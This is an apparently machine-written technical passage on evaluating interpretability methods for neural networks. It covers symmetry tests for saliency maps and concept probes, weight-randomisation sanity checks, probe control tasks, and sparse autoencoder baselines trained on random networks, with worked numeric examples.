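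### Why the gradient moves with the input

The simplest saliency map is the gradient ∇f(x), which lists how fast the output changes as each input number increases. Treat g as a matrix that multiplies x. Because f(gx) = f(x) holds for every x, both sides have the same derivative, and the chain rule gives

gᵀ∇f(gx) = ∇f(x), so ∇f(gx) = (gᵀ)⁻¹∇f(x),

where gᵀ is g with its rows and columns swapped. A matrix that preserves lengths and angles is called orthogonal, and for such a matrix (gᵀ)⁻¹ is g itself. Then ∇f(gx) = g∇f(x), which is equivariance. Rotations, reflections and reorderings are all orthogonal.

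When a symmetry stretches the input, the gradient may not change in the same way as the input. For example, the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ doesn't change if x₁ doubles and x₂ halves. But its gradient is (x₂, x₁), so the first entry of the gradient halves while the first entry of the input doubles. This change is predictable, but a tester who set g′ = g, expecting the gradient to transform as the input does, would wrongly record a failure.

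Integrated gradients, a widely used refinement, needs more. It takes a baseline b, an input meant to carry no information (often a black image), and moves in a straight line from b to x. The score for entry i is

eᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × the average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the line.

For this to be equivariant, the baseline has to be invariant (gb = b for every g). The line from b to gx is then the transformed copy of the line from b to x, and the gradients along it transform as above. Because the formula multiplies two lists entry by entry, the transformation must also be a permutation, which only reorders the entries. Reordering both lists and then multiplying them gives the same result as multiplying first and then reordering, but this doesn't hold for transformations that mix entries together.

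The function f(x, y) = x² + y² gives a point's squared distance from the origin. A quarter-turn about the origin takes (2, 1) to (−1, 2) and leaves f unchanged. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients returns (4, 1) before the turn and (1, 4) after it. Rotating (4, 1) as if it were a point gives (−1, 4), which has a cosine similarity of 0.88 with (1, 4). This mismatch is hardly a flaw in the method, since importance scores aren't coordinates and there is no good reason to rotate them as if they were.

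The guarantee covers whole-pixel shifts that wrap round the edges and quarter-turns of a square image, because these only reorder pixels. It doesn't cover a 30-degree rotation, because interpolation mixes neighbouring pixels. Feature ablation replaces one entry at a time with its baseline value and records how much the output falls. It is equivariant under the same two conditions as integrated gradients.

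### A ring of three pixels

A small example shows how much the baseline matters. Three pixels are arranged in a ring, and the group consists of the three shifts around it. The model sums the squared pixel values, so it is exactly invariant. Integrated gradients gives pixel i the score xᵢ² − bᵢ², where xᵢ is the pixel's value and bᵢ is its baseline value.

Let the input be (3, 1, 2). With the baseline (0, 0, 0), the explanation is (9, 1, 4). Shifting the input one place to the right gives (2, 3, 1). Its explanation is (4, 9, 1), which is the original explanation shifted the same way. The same happens for the other shift, so the equivariance score is 1.

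Now let the baseline be (3, 0, 0), which is bright in the first position only.

| Shift | Input | Explanation | Original explanation, shifted | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 1, 2) | (0, 1, 4) | (0, 1, 4) | 1 |
| 1 | (2, 3, 1) | (−5, 9, 1) | (4, 0, 1) | −0.45 |
| 2 | (1, 2, 3) | (−8, 4, 9) | (1, 4, 0) | 0.15 |

The mean is about 0.24, or −0.15 without the automatic 1 in the first row. The model treats the three positions alike, but the explanation gives a lower value to whatever is in the first position.

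A more familiar check for integrated gradients, whether the pixel attributions add up to f(x) − f(b), would miss this. That difference is 14 − 9 = 5, and all three explanations add up to 5. Each map is correct in the narrow sense that it accounts for the difference between its input and that particular baseline. If the tester shifted the baseline along with the input, the score would go back to 1. The mistake is to hold a lopsided baseline fixed and then read the map as showing which pixels the model relies on.

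### What a concept explanation needs from its layer

A concept method passes a layer's representation h(x) to a classifier c, so e(x) = c(h(x)). If the layer is invariant, then

e(gx) = c(h(gx)) = c(h(x)) = e(x).

That is the whole proof. It makes no assumption about c, so a probe with random weights would pass too.

An equivariant layer provides no such guarantee. It satisfies h(gx) = ρh(x), where ρ is a matrix that depends on g, so a linear probe with weights w returns w·h(x) on the original input and w·ρh(x) on the transformed one. The two agree for every possible activation only if ρᵀw = w. In a layer whose activations shift with the image, the probe must therefore give the same weight to every position, which ordinary probe training does not enforce.

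Example-importance methods divide in a similar way. Some compare the test input's representation at a given layer with those of the training examples, and they need that layer to be invariant. Others, such as influence functions, use the model's loss, which depends on the input only through f(x), so Crabbé and van der Schaar can prove them invariant without any condition on the layer. However, influence functions differentiate the loss with respect to the network's weights, so the network has to stay invariant when its weights change slightly. A network with the symmetry built in meets this condition, but one that has only learned the symmetry might not.

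### The experiments

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested 12 methods on seven datasets.

| Data | Transformations | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Electrocardiograms | Shifts in time, wrapping round | Convolutional network |
| Mutagenicity (molecules) | Renumbering the atoms | Graph network |
| ModelNet40 (3D objects, as clouds of points) | Reordering the points | Deep Set, which pools over points |
| IMDb (film reviews) | Reordering the words | Bag-of-words network |
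| FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) | 100 combinations of horizontal and vertical shifts | Convolutional network |
| CIFAR100 and STL10 (photographs) | Quarter-turns and reflections | WideResNet, only nearly invariant |

The film reviews are an odd case because reordering words isn't a symmetry of the task. The test is still valid, since the scores require only a symmetry of the model, and a bag-of-words network counts words regardless of their order.

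On the exactly invariant models, integrated gradients and feature ablation with a zero baseline behaved as proved. Gradient SHAP and feature permutation failed because they use random baselines, which need not be invariant. Crabbé and van der Schaar show five clothing pictures for which the cosine between the expected and actual Gradient SHAP maps was between 0.06 and 0.21, although the model's predictions hardly changed. They chose these pictures to illustrate failure, so the values are not typical. They recommend using an invariant baseline, and only with methods that preserve its invariance.

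Some of this disagreement may be noise. A method that draws random baselines can return different maps for the same unshifted picture, and a tester can measure this variation by running the method twice. More draws would reduce the noise, but they would make the method equivariant only if a baseline and its shifted copies were equally likely to be drawn.

The concept experiments compared concept activation vectors (CAVs), which represent a concept as a direction in activation space, with concept activation regions (CARs), which represent it as a region with a curved boundary. The concepts were ones that the transformations shouldn't affect, such as types of abnormal heartbeat, chemical groups known to make molecules toxic, and whether an object has a foot. Both methods gave invariant explanations when applied to invariant layers, but not when applied to equivariant ones. In the heartbeat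 network, the last convolutional layer is equivariant, and the next layer is invariant because the network averages each channel over time between them.

The equivariant layer has 128 channels at each of 187 time steps, or about 24,000 numbers, and each heartbeat probe had 200 training examples. It's not surprising that a linear probe with so many weights and so few examples failed to treat all the time steps alike.

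Crabbé and van der Schaar recommend putting concept classifiers on invariant layers. This makes the explanations consistent, but it also makes the symmetry test uninformative, because any classifier on an invariant layer passes it.

### Averaging an explanation over the group

If a method isn't invariant, the user can make it so by explaining every transformed version of the input and averaging the results:

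e_inv(x) = (1/|G|) Σ e(gx).

Averaging an explanation over every shift in the group makes it invariant, because shifting the input only changes the order of the transformed inputs being averaged. On the heartbeats and the clothing pictures, Crabbé and van der Schaar found that the invariance of both concept methods, CARs and CAVs, rose steadily as they averaged over more shifts and reached 1 with the whole group. CARs improved faster.

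Averaging an explanation over the orbit changes its meaning. For a concept classifier, the average is the fraction of the orbit in which the classifier detects the concept. A value of 0.6 describes the whole orbit, and the classifier may still have been wrong about the user's input. Crabbé and van der Schaar prefer methods that are invariant by design and consider averaging the next best option. They add that averaging makes sense only when the model itself is invariant. Averaging also makes the test uninformative, since any method passes afterwards.

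For saliency maps, one has to undo each transformation before averaging, or the scores for different parts of the picture get mixed together. In the ring of three pixels with the baseline (3, 0, 0), undoing the shifts turns the three explanations into (0, 1, 4), (9, 1, −5) and (9, −8, 4), which average to (6, −2, 1). This average and the zero-baseline explanation (9, 1, 4) are both equivariant, so the equivariance score is 1 for each and doesn't distinguish them, even though they give the middle pixel scores of opposite sign.

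*DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) applies the same procedure to vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches. The patches leave a grid in the saliency map that stays fixed to the frame when the picture moves. The method transforms the picture slightly, computes the map, undoes the transformation and averages over many repetitions. This suppresses the grid and keeps whatever moves with the picture. Wróbel and colleagues acknowledge that the grid-like components contribute to the model's overall behaviour, but remove them because they look much the same for every image and so explain little about any one prediction. This may suit a reader who wants to locate an object in the image, but it suits a tester less well, because the cleaned map leaves out something the network does.

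*Playing the network backward* (2026) averages over 50 random combinations of rotations up to 10 degrees, small shifts and flips. It presents the average as optional smoothing and does not claim that it is exact, because these transformers are only approximately invariant and the small rotations do not form a group, since two in a row can add up to more than 10 degrees.

### Models that are nearly invariant

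Most trained networks respect a symmetry only approximately, and even a small departure from exact symmetry can greatly weaken the guarantees for saliency maps. Crabbé and van der Schaar followed a WideResNet through training and found that its predictions stayed almost invariant while its gradient lost its equivariance. They also tested convolutional networks in which they had replaced the final averaging step with one that keeps positions separate. After training on shifted copies, such a network was nearly invariant, but the scores for saliency methods fell substantially.

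The appendix gives numbers for the WideResNet trained on STL10, tested on photographs of the same classes from another collection:

| Method | What it scores | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Parts of the input | 0.87 |
| DeepLift | Parts of the input | 0.85 |
| Gradient SHAP | Parts of the input | 0.81 |
| Influence functions | Training examples, from the loss | 0.99 |
| TracIn | Training examples, from the loss | 0.99 |
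| Representation similarity, later layer | Training examples, from activations | 0.98 |
| Representation similarity, early equivariant layer | Training examples, from activations | 0.64 |

Integrated gradients would score exactly 1 on an invariant model, so its 0.87 comes from the model's small departures from symmetry. Its lead over Gradient SHAP was large on the clothing pictures but is only 0.06 here.

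Adding 0.01 × sin(1000x₁) to the sum of squares in the ring example shows how an almost invariant model can have a badly asymmetric gradient. The output for (3, 1, 2) is about 14, and shifting the input changes it by at most 0.02. But the new term adds 10 × cos(1000x₁) to the first entry of the gradient. This can be anything from −10 to 10, while the original entries were 6, 2 and 4. The term would barely change integrated gradients with a zero baseline, because averaging along the line cancels it. The cancellation is evidently incomplete in real networks, which aren't sums of separate terms.

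The gradient in this example correctly describes the model's local sensitivity. Crabbé and van der Schaar expect a faithful explanation of an approximately invariant model to keep a high score. That seems too strong, because the derivation of the gradient rule uses f(gx) = f(x) at every point around x, and near-equality of the outputs does not constrain the slopes. In their last guideline, they are more cautious and warn against assuming that the model's invariance and the explanation's invariance rise and fall together.

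Whether a model counts as nearly invariant also depends on the measure. Crabbé and van der Schaar use the cosine between the class-probability vectors for the original and transformed inputs. Suppose a two-class model gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 when an image is in one orientation and 0.90 when it is in another. The cosine is 0.995, but the gap between the two logits falls from 4.6 to 2.2. The cosine is therefore a poor guide for a saliency method that explains a logit.

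### Whose failure is it?

If a model is exactly invariant to shifts, a saliency map that fails to follow a shift is strong evidence against the saliency method. The model gives the same output for every image and its shifted copy, so the failure must come from something in the method, such as its baseline or its random draws. This assumes that the transformation only reorders pixels and that the tester has checked the invariance of the whole function, not just a few outputs.

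When a network isn't exactly invariant, it is harder to tell whether a change in the explanation comes from the network or from the explanation method. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) object to the common practice of perturbing an image slightly and counting any change in the explanation against the method. When they added slight noise to one image, about half of the noisy copies were misclassified, and for those copies the explanation should change. They propose comparing explanations only between inputs that get the same predicted class and nearly the same logit for it, so that the score reflects the explanation method and not the network's own fragility. The same filter would improve a symmetry test on an ordinary network, but it isn't sufficient, because two inputs can have the same logit and very different gradients, as the ripple shows.

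A network can also reach the same answer from different evidence. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, point out that flipping or rotating a photograph may lead a model to rely on a different region, even an irrelevant one, without changing the predicted class. A faithful saliency map should then not flip or rotate with the photograph. They cite Crabbé and van der Schaar's scores as a way to diagnose explanations of a fixed model, but propose changing the model instead.

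Jiao and colleagues' explanation method searches for the image regions that best support the prediction when shown alone. On a vision transformer, the regions it found before and after a flip overlapped little. The stability score, which measures overlap and penalises very large regions, was 0.14. They then fine-tuned the model so that a search on the transformed image would pick the corresponding regions. Stability rose to 0.27, and accuracy fell from 93.6% to 93.3%. Two earlier training methods that align gradient-based maps left stability at 0.14 and 0.13.

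Changing the model nearly doubled the score, so the search can't have been the only cause of the low initial score. This result is not conclusive, because the same kind of search had supplied the training targets, and the results with a gradient-based method were mixed. It is still a good reason not to rank saliency methods by their equivariance on an ordinary network, because a method that hid changes in the evidence the model uses would rank highest.

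Concept probes are a harder case even when the model is exactly invariant, because an intermediate layer may encode position or orientation that later layers discard. Crabbé and van der Schaar say that a non-invariant concept classifier on an equivariant layer fails to generalise, since it ignores a symmetry that the layer encodes. Their criticism is fair if someone presents the probe's direction as representing "shoe" when it represents "shoe" only in some positions. But a non-invariant probe doesn't show that the layer lacks the concept, or that a better linear probe exists.

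If two pixels are lit in a ring of four, shifting the ring never changes whether the lit pixels are neighbours. But no linear probe on the pixels can classify all six arrangements correctly. With weights w₁ to w₄ in order around the ring, w₁ + w₂ and w₃ + w₄ would have to be above some threshold, and w₁ + w₃ and w₂ + w₄ below it. Each pair of sums adds up to the total of all four weights, so that total would have to be both above and below twice the threshold, which is impossible. A later layer could still compute the concept easily, so a failed probe on the pixels shows only that the concept can't be decoded linearly at this layer.

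Invariance is also the wrong expectation for some concepts, such as "upright". *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* suggests how to set a better one. In its experiments on pictures of simple shapes, a fitted linear map explained more than 97% of the variance in three vision models' activations after rotation. A tester can use such a map to adjust a probe trained on upright shapes, then check whether the adjusted probe works on rotated ones. For a layer that encodes orientation, this test is fairer than requiring the original probe to give the same answer at every rotation.

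### Ties, and the limits of a perfect score

An input x has a symmetry of its own if some transformation g leaves it unchanged (gx = x). An equivariant explanation must then satisfy e(x) = ge(x), so the parts that g exchanges must get equal scores. *Automorphism-Induced Non-Canonicity in Top-k Explanations of Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Tao and Tan, 2026) studies this consequence for molecules. It builds on Crabbé and van der Schaar's proof that integrated gradients is equivariant on graphs, and treats equivariance as a constraint that forces tied scores.

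One example is a molecule with two nitro groups in interchangeable positions. Integrated gradients correctly gives both groups the same score. But chemists usually see only the few highest-scoring edges (bonds) of the graph, and the cut-off can fall between edges with equal scores. When only the top ten edges were shown, the number two influential papers report for molecules, exactly one of the two groups appeared in 6 of 25 such molecules. Which group appeared depended on the order in which the software stored the edges. In every case, an explanation with the other group instead did equally well when tested on the model.

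Xu and colleagues found such symmetries in 93.4% of the molecules in Mutagenicity, the dataset that Crabbé and van der Schaar also used. A rule that always breaks ties by storage order gets a perfect stability score, although its choice is arbitrary. To address this, Xu and colleagues propose reporting all the interchangeable edges together. This adds an average of 0.43 edges per molecule to the report.

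Crabbé and van der Schaar describe their scores as one dimension of robustness among several, useful mostly for models that are at least approximately invariant. Their theory covers only finite groups. They also compared equivariance with an older measure, sensitivity, the largest change in an explanation under a tiny perturbation of the input. Across 1,000 heartbeats, more sensitive explanations tended to be less equivariant, but the correlation ranged from −0.62 for integrated gradients to only −0.23 for feature ablation. The two measures detect different faults, and Crabbé and van der Schaar recommend using both.

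## Controls that show what passes without being right

An explanation can get a perfect symmetry score without depending on the model. A concept method that reports "whiskers" for every picture gives the same answer before and after any shift, so its invariance score is 1. A saliency method that always returns the same uniform grey map gets an equivariance score of 1, because shifting a uniform map doesn't change it. A method that returns the photograph itself as the saliency map also scores 1, because the map moves exactly as the photograph does.

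Edge detectors are a more realistic worry, because their output looks like an explanation. In the ring of three pixels, a simple edge detector scores each pixel by how much its value differs from the next pixel's. For (3, 1, 2) it returns (2, 1, 1). For the shifted input (2, 3, 1) it returns (1, 2, 1), the first map moved one place to the right. The map shifts with the input in this way for every input and every model, because the edge detector never uses the model.

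A symmetry score means little until the tester knows what an uninformative method would score. To find out, the tester needs controls, which are comparisons that should fail.

### Randomised weights and labels

The best-known control comes from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. It replaces a trained network's weights with random ones and recomputes the saliency map for the same picture. The map should change, because one that stays the same can't depend on what the network learned. The paper randomised the layers cumulatively, from output to input, and also one at a time with the others left intact. It used Inception v3, a large classifier of photographs, and small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

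The plain gradient changed, as did GradCAM, which weights the channels of the last convolutional layer by their effect on the class score. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it computes the gradient back through the network, stayed the same no matter how many layers were random. The paper cites theoretical work by Nie and colleagues suggesting that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input picture, which would explain why the weights matter so little.

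The result for integrated gradients depends on how the maps are compared. The rank correlation between signed maps from the original and randomised networks fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The maps stayed similar when compared by absolute value, and the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised. The method multiplies the gradient by the difference between the input and a baseline, so with a black baseline, a black background scores zero whatever the weights are, and the object's shape remains visible.

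In a companion test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it fitted more than 95% of them. The network memorised its training set and could only guess on new images. If a method produces the same map for this network as for one trained on the true labels, the map can't be explaining how images relate to their labels. The gradient and GradCAM maps changed again. The guided backpropagation map changed somewhat, but still assigned positive importance to most of the digit, so a reader could easily have mistaken it for a sensible explanation.

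The paper describes both tests as searches for invariances. Every explanation method is unaffected by some changes to the data or the model, and if one of those changes matters for a task, the method is unsuitable for that task. A method should have the invariance that a symmetry test checks for, but not the one that a randomisation test checks for.

### Objections to the randomisation test

If the task is too easy, a saliency map can stay the same when a random network replaces the trained one. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only object in its picture. A random network may respond mostly to the digit, and the correct map for the trained network also highlights it, so the two maps can agree even if the saliency method is sound.

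Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the correct map would differ from a random network's map. In one, the network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, each picture joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks, and it highlighted the relevant photograph. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the method's earlier failure may be an artefact of the original tasks, and that the test, done carefully, may be too weak to separate existing methods, since both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient pass it.

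Passing is also too easy for methods with noisy output. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, examined the structural similarity index, a common way to compare two maps. For each patch of the picture, the index contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance of maps A and B, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If both maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the factor. The index then reports almost no similarity, which is the best possible result on this test. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so some of their success may come from this. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that randomising the weights may itself add noise, by making the network's function less smooth.

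Binder and colleagues also show that a faithful map should keep some of its structure when later layers are randomised. If the early layers ignore a patch of plain water, no later layer can respond to it, so the patch should get a low score both before and after the randomisation. Many networks also have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer. When the researchers randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, which has these connections, its class scores for 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original ones. Because the network had changed only partly, a faithful map should not have changed completely.

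These problems help explain why the randomisation test conflicts with another kind of test. Binder and colleagues blurred the regions that each map ranked highest and measured how far the network's prediction fell. Guided backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients, reversing their order on the randomisation test. Blurring creates unnatural pictures, so it isn't a perfect standard either. Binder and colleagues accept that randomising the weights should affect an explanation, but they recommend using the test only as a yes-or-no check, since a bigger change doesn't make one passing method better than another.

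*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) did not follow that advice. It applied the test to its own saliency maps, found low similarity after randomisation, and took this to suggest that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. Low similarity shows only that the maps depend on the weights, and noise would also have produced it.

Researchers have proposed several repairs. Binder and colleagues suggest comparing the maps only at pixels to which the network responds, and leaving out the part of an explanation that passes through skip connections. They admit that such refinements have to be fitted to each architecture. Hedström and colleagues, in *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2024), propose averaging each explanation over noisy copies of the input before comparing, to reduce the effect of noise in the method. They also propose replacing the comparison between maps with a check of whether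 explanations become more complex once the network is fully random.

### A shift that the network cancels

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, built a control by adding a constant to every input and adjusting the biases in the network's first layer (the fixed numbers it adds to its sums) to cancel the constant. The original and adjusted networks then do the same calculation from the first layer onward, so one would expect identical explanations for both.

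The model f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ takes two pixels as input, and it maps (3, 1) to 7. If we add 5 to each pixel and use the model f(x) − 15 instead, the input becomes (8, 6) and the output is still 16 + 6 − 15 = 7.

| Method | Original | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | (6, 1) | (16, 6) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline moved to (5, 5) | (6, 1) | (6, 1) |

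The third row shows that the baseline, not the method, causes the apparent failure in the second. The input (0, 0) has a different meaning in the adjusted model than in the original, so a tester who leaves the baseline at zero is making two different comparisons. The lopsided baseline in the ring caused the same problem.

An edge detector passes this control because adding the same number to every pixel leaves the differences between pixels unchanged. The test detects explanations that depend on an arbitrary choice of units, but it doesn't check whether they depend on the model.

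### Control tasks for probes

A probe can score well by learning the task itself instead of reading something the network has computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure this with a control task. If the real task is to label each word in a sentence with its part of speech, the control task gives every distinct word a random label and keeps it wherever the word appears. "Dog" might get label 7 in every sentence. Nothing about the language predicts these labels, so the probe has to memorise them.

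They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A probe that scored 97% on the real task and 93% on the control task would have a selectivity of only 4 points, and its 97% would be weak evidence that the representation encodes parts of speech. In their experiments, linear probes and small neural networks were about equally accurate at labelling parts of speech, but the linear probes were much more selective.

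A control task is useful in a symmetry test because a memorised label can be perfectly invariant. If "dog" is randomly assigned label 7, it keeps that label when "the dog barked" becomes "the dog barked loudly", so a probe that had memorised the random labels would pass any test that changed only the other words. The tester should run the control probe on the same reworded sentences and report both scores. For a probe of whole sentences, the control is a classifier given only the surface text, and for a concept vector it is a random direction.

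### Sparse autoencoders trained on random networks

For sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the equivalent of randomising the weights is to train an SAE on the activations of a random network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with several random versions, including the model before training and one in which they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance.

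A language model scored the features in two steps. In one call, it described a feature from texts that activate it. In the next, it was given texts with some words marked and judged from the description whether those words activate the feature. In many settings, especially with larger networks, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones.

The score does measure something, because it fell to near chance on another control. In that control, the researchers gave the trained model a new random vector each time a word appeared, so "dog" had no consistent representation. The high scores for the random networks must therefore come from something that remains when the weights are random but is lost when a word's vector changes each time it appears.

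A feature that tracks word identity can be easy to describe and predict without reflecting any learning. In a network with all its weights randomised, one feature responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Heap and colleagues give a simple reason why random weights can preserve such structure. Suppose an activation is x = Dz, where z is a list with few non-zero entries and the columns of D are the feature directions. Multiplying by any matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The feature directions change, but the same few entries of z are active, and an SAE may be able to find them. They also found signs that random layers can make activations look sparser than they were, and they leave open which effect matters more.

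Heap and colleagues did separate the trained models from the random ones with a different measure, how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens (words or pieces of words). In the trained models the spread grew with depth, while features from random models mostly responded to one token or a few. Only the trained models had features that covered many tokens and still matched their descriptions. A rewording that replaces the key word should also separate these features from those tied to particular tokens, since a feature that responds only to "Stark" can't respond once that word is gone.

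### Freezing half of the autoencoder

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the network. They began with the synthetic test described earlier, in which each 100-dimensional activation combined about 20 of 3,200 features. Each SAE had the right dictionary size and number of active entries.

When all the features were equally common, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of entries for every input, recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. One of them, BatchTopK, which fixes only the average number of active entries, found close matches for 3 of the 3,200 features.

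The recovery rates of 7 to 9% mentioned earlier come from a more realistic version, in which some features were up to 20,000 times more common than others. TopK recovered 43% of the features in this version, but these too were mainly the most common ones. Given these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, so an SAE can reconstruct much of the data while missing most of the features.

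The features in this data occur independently, which is unrealistic. On a separate benchmark with correlated features, TopK again did best and the other designs had poor matches. But TopK's advantage did not carry over to a real language model, where partly random versions of it were competitive with the trained one.

The researchers built three baselines for real activations. An SAE's encoder determines which features are active, and its decoder holds each feature's direction and rebuilds the activation.

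- The frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training, while the encoder learns.
- The soft-frozen decoder can move, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- The frozen encoder keeps its random weights, so training sets only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

The table gives results for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, averaged over three training runs. Probing is the accuracy of predicting a property from the single best feature, where guessing gives 0.50. Editing measures whether changing features can make the model place Paris in Japan without altering other facts about the city.

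| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The near-ties in the paper's summary for probing and editing come from different baselines. No single baseline matches the trained SAE on everything.

The baselines are also only partly random. Probing and interpretability scores depend on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. Freezing the decoder still lets the encoder learn, so it is a weak control for either score. Freezing the encoder is a stricter control, and that baseline does worse. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7 for interpretability, so the near-tie of 0.87 against 0.90 must come from a baseline with a trained encoder.

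The soft-frozen decoder's directions must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting points, which still lets them change considerably. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a direction at this limit can reach a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to its starting point. Two random directions in this layer's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues prove that a given true feature is very unlikely to lie within the permitted range, but a cosine of 0.6 could still carry a good deal of learned information. Their results under tighter limits are therefore more informative. With a minimum cosine of 0.95, which allows at most 0.31 with a direction at right angles, the editing score fell only to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64.

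The editing score needs its own baseline. It averages the rate at which the target fact changes and the rate at which other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. On layer 19 of the same model, every SAE, trained or not, scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so ties there show only that none of the edits did much. On layer 12, the frozen decoder's score of 0.55 is much closer to 0.5 than to the trained SAE's 0.72.

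### How far this counts against SAEs

Some of the near-ties may reflect imprecise scores. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the standard scores five times on one SAE, changing only the random seed. Two single runs of the one-feature probing score must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable, but the gap between the frozen decoder and the trained SAE is 0.029. A version of the score that uses 113 datasets instead of 5 needs a difference of only 0.004, so repeating the frozen comparisons with it would be worthwhile. Two other common scores, which measure what happens when features are removed, got worse as SAEs trained for longer, and Chanin advises against using them.

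Chanin's tests on synthetic data also include a positive control, an SAE whose features are exactly the true ones. Such a control is useful in any test of this kind because, if a perfect SAE scored badly, the scoring method would be wrong.

Korznikov and colleagues found a greater advantage for trained SAEs than their headline suggests. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, in 21 of 30 for probing and in 20 of 30 for editing. They present the work as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs. Heap and colleagues similarly say they do not claim SAEs learn nothing extra from trained models. They cite earlier work in which SAEs extracted far more structure from trained chess-playing networks than from random ones, and interpretability scores distinguished trained one-layer language models from random ones.

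Another defence of SAEs is that they can be useful even if they don't find the model's true features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. In one case, only 30% of the features were shared between runs of an SAE with 131,000 features, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B. They conclude that an SAE is a useful way to break up activations, not a complete list of what the model uses. The usefulness of SAEs is also disputed. On the AxBench benchmark, simple baselines beat SAEs at steering a model's output, but a later paper, *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines*, argues the opposite.

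The evidence indicates that trained SAEs contain something that random ones lack, but high scores on the usual benchmarks do not establish that a particular feature is real. Anyone who runs a symmetry test on SAE features should therefore also report its results for a frozen-encoder SAE and for an SAE trained on a random network.

### Circular tests

A tester can't use a symmetry to check a method that was built to respect it. The clearest case is averaging over the group, which makes any deterministic method pass, whatever the model computes. On the ring of three pixels, a method that always returns (1, 0, 0) fails the symmetry test. Realigning and averaging its three maps gives (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which passes but is just as uninformative.

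Training on the symmetry produces a weaker version of the same problem. If someone trains a probe on rotated pictures with their original labels, or adds a penalty that makes an SAE's features agree across paraphrases, a good score on new examples shows that the training generalised, but not that the probe or SAE describes the model better. A transformation left out of training is a fairer test, provided it isn't a combination of the ones used.

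A test is also circular if a researcher selects features for their invariance and then presents that invariance as evidence. Suppose 1% of uninformative features would pass a paraphrase test by luck. In a dictionary of 73,728 features, the size Korznikov and colleagues used for Gemma, about 740 would pass even if none were informative. Researchers can avoid this circularity by choosing features using one set of texts and testing them on another.

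The test is circular only when the explanation method gets the symmetry from something other than the model. Training the model on shifted photographs does not make the test circular, because the test needs a model that respects shifts, and this training may produce one.

### Combining the two tests

Symmetry and randomisation tests each detect some failures that the other misses. An edge detector passes the symmetry test but fails the randomisation test. Random noise passes the randomisation test because it differs between two networks, but it fails the symmetry test because it also differs between a picture and its shifted copy.

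The symmetry test can also be run on the randomised network. A convolutional network with random weights still largely follows whole-pixel shifts, so a good score there shows how much the architecture contributes. If a network has to learn the symmetry, the random network will usually lack it, and a method that still passes is probably not describing the network.

An explanation can pass both tests and still be wrong. For example, a method could assign a random importance to each brightness level, using the network's weights as the seed. For a given network, a pixel's score would depend only on its own brightness, so the map would shift with the image. New weights would produce new scores, so the map would also change under randomisation. But it wouldn't show how the network reaches its answer.

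The table assumes that the tester has already confirmed that the trained model respects the symmetry.

| | Explanation changes when the weights are randomised | Explanation stays the same when the weights are randomised |
|---|---|---|
| **Follows the symmetry** | It depends on the weights and treats equivalent inputs alike. A faithful explanation of an exactly invariant model belongs here, but so does the seeded brightness map, so the method needs further tests. | It probably reflects the input or the architecture, as an edge detector does. The tester should repeat the randomisation on a task where the correct map differs from a random network's. |
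| **Breaks the symmetry** | It may be noise, or have a lopsided baseline. If the model is only approximately invariant, it may also be an accurate account of the model's uneven sensitivity. | It reflects neither the symmetry nor what the network learned. A map that highlights the top-left corner of every picture is an example, and the tester can reject it. |

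## Testing concept vectors in image classifiers

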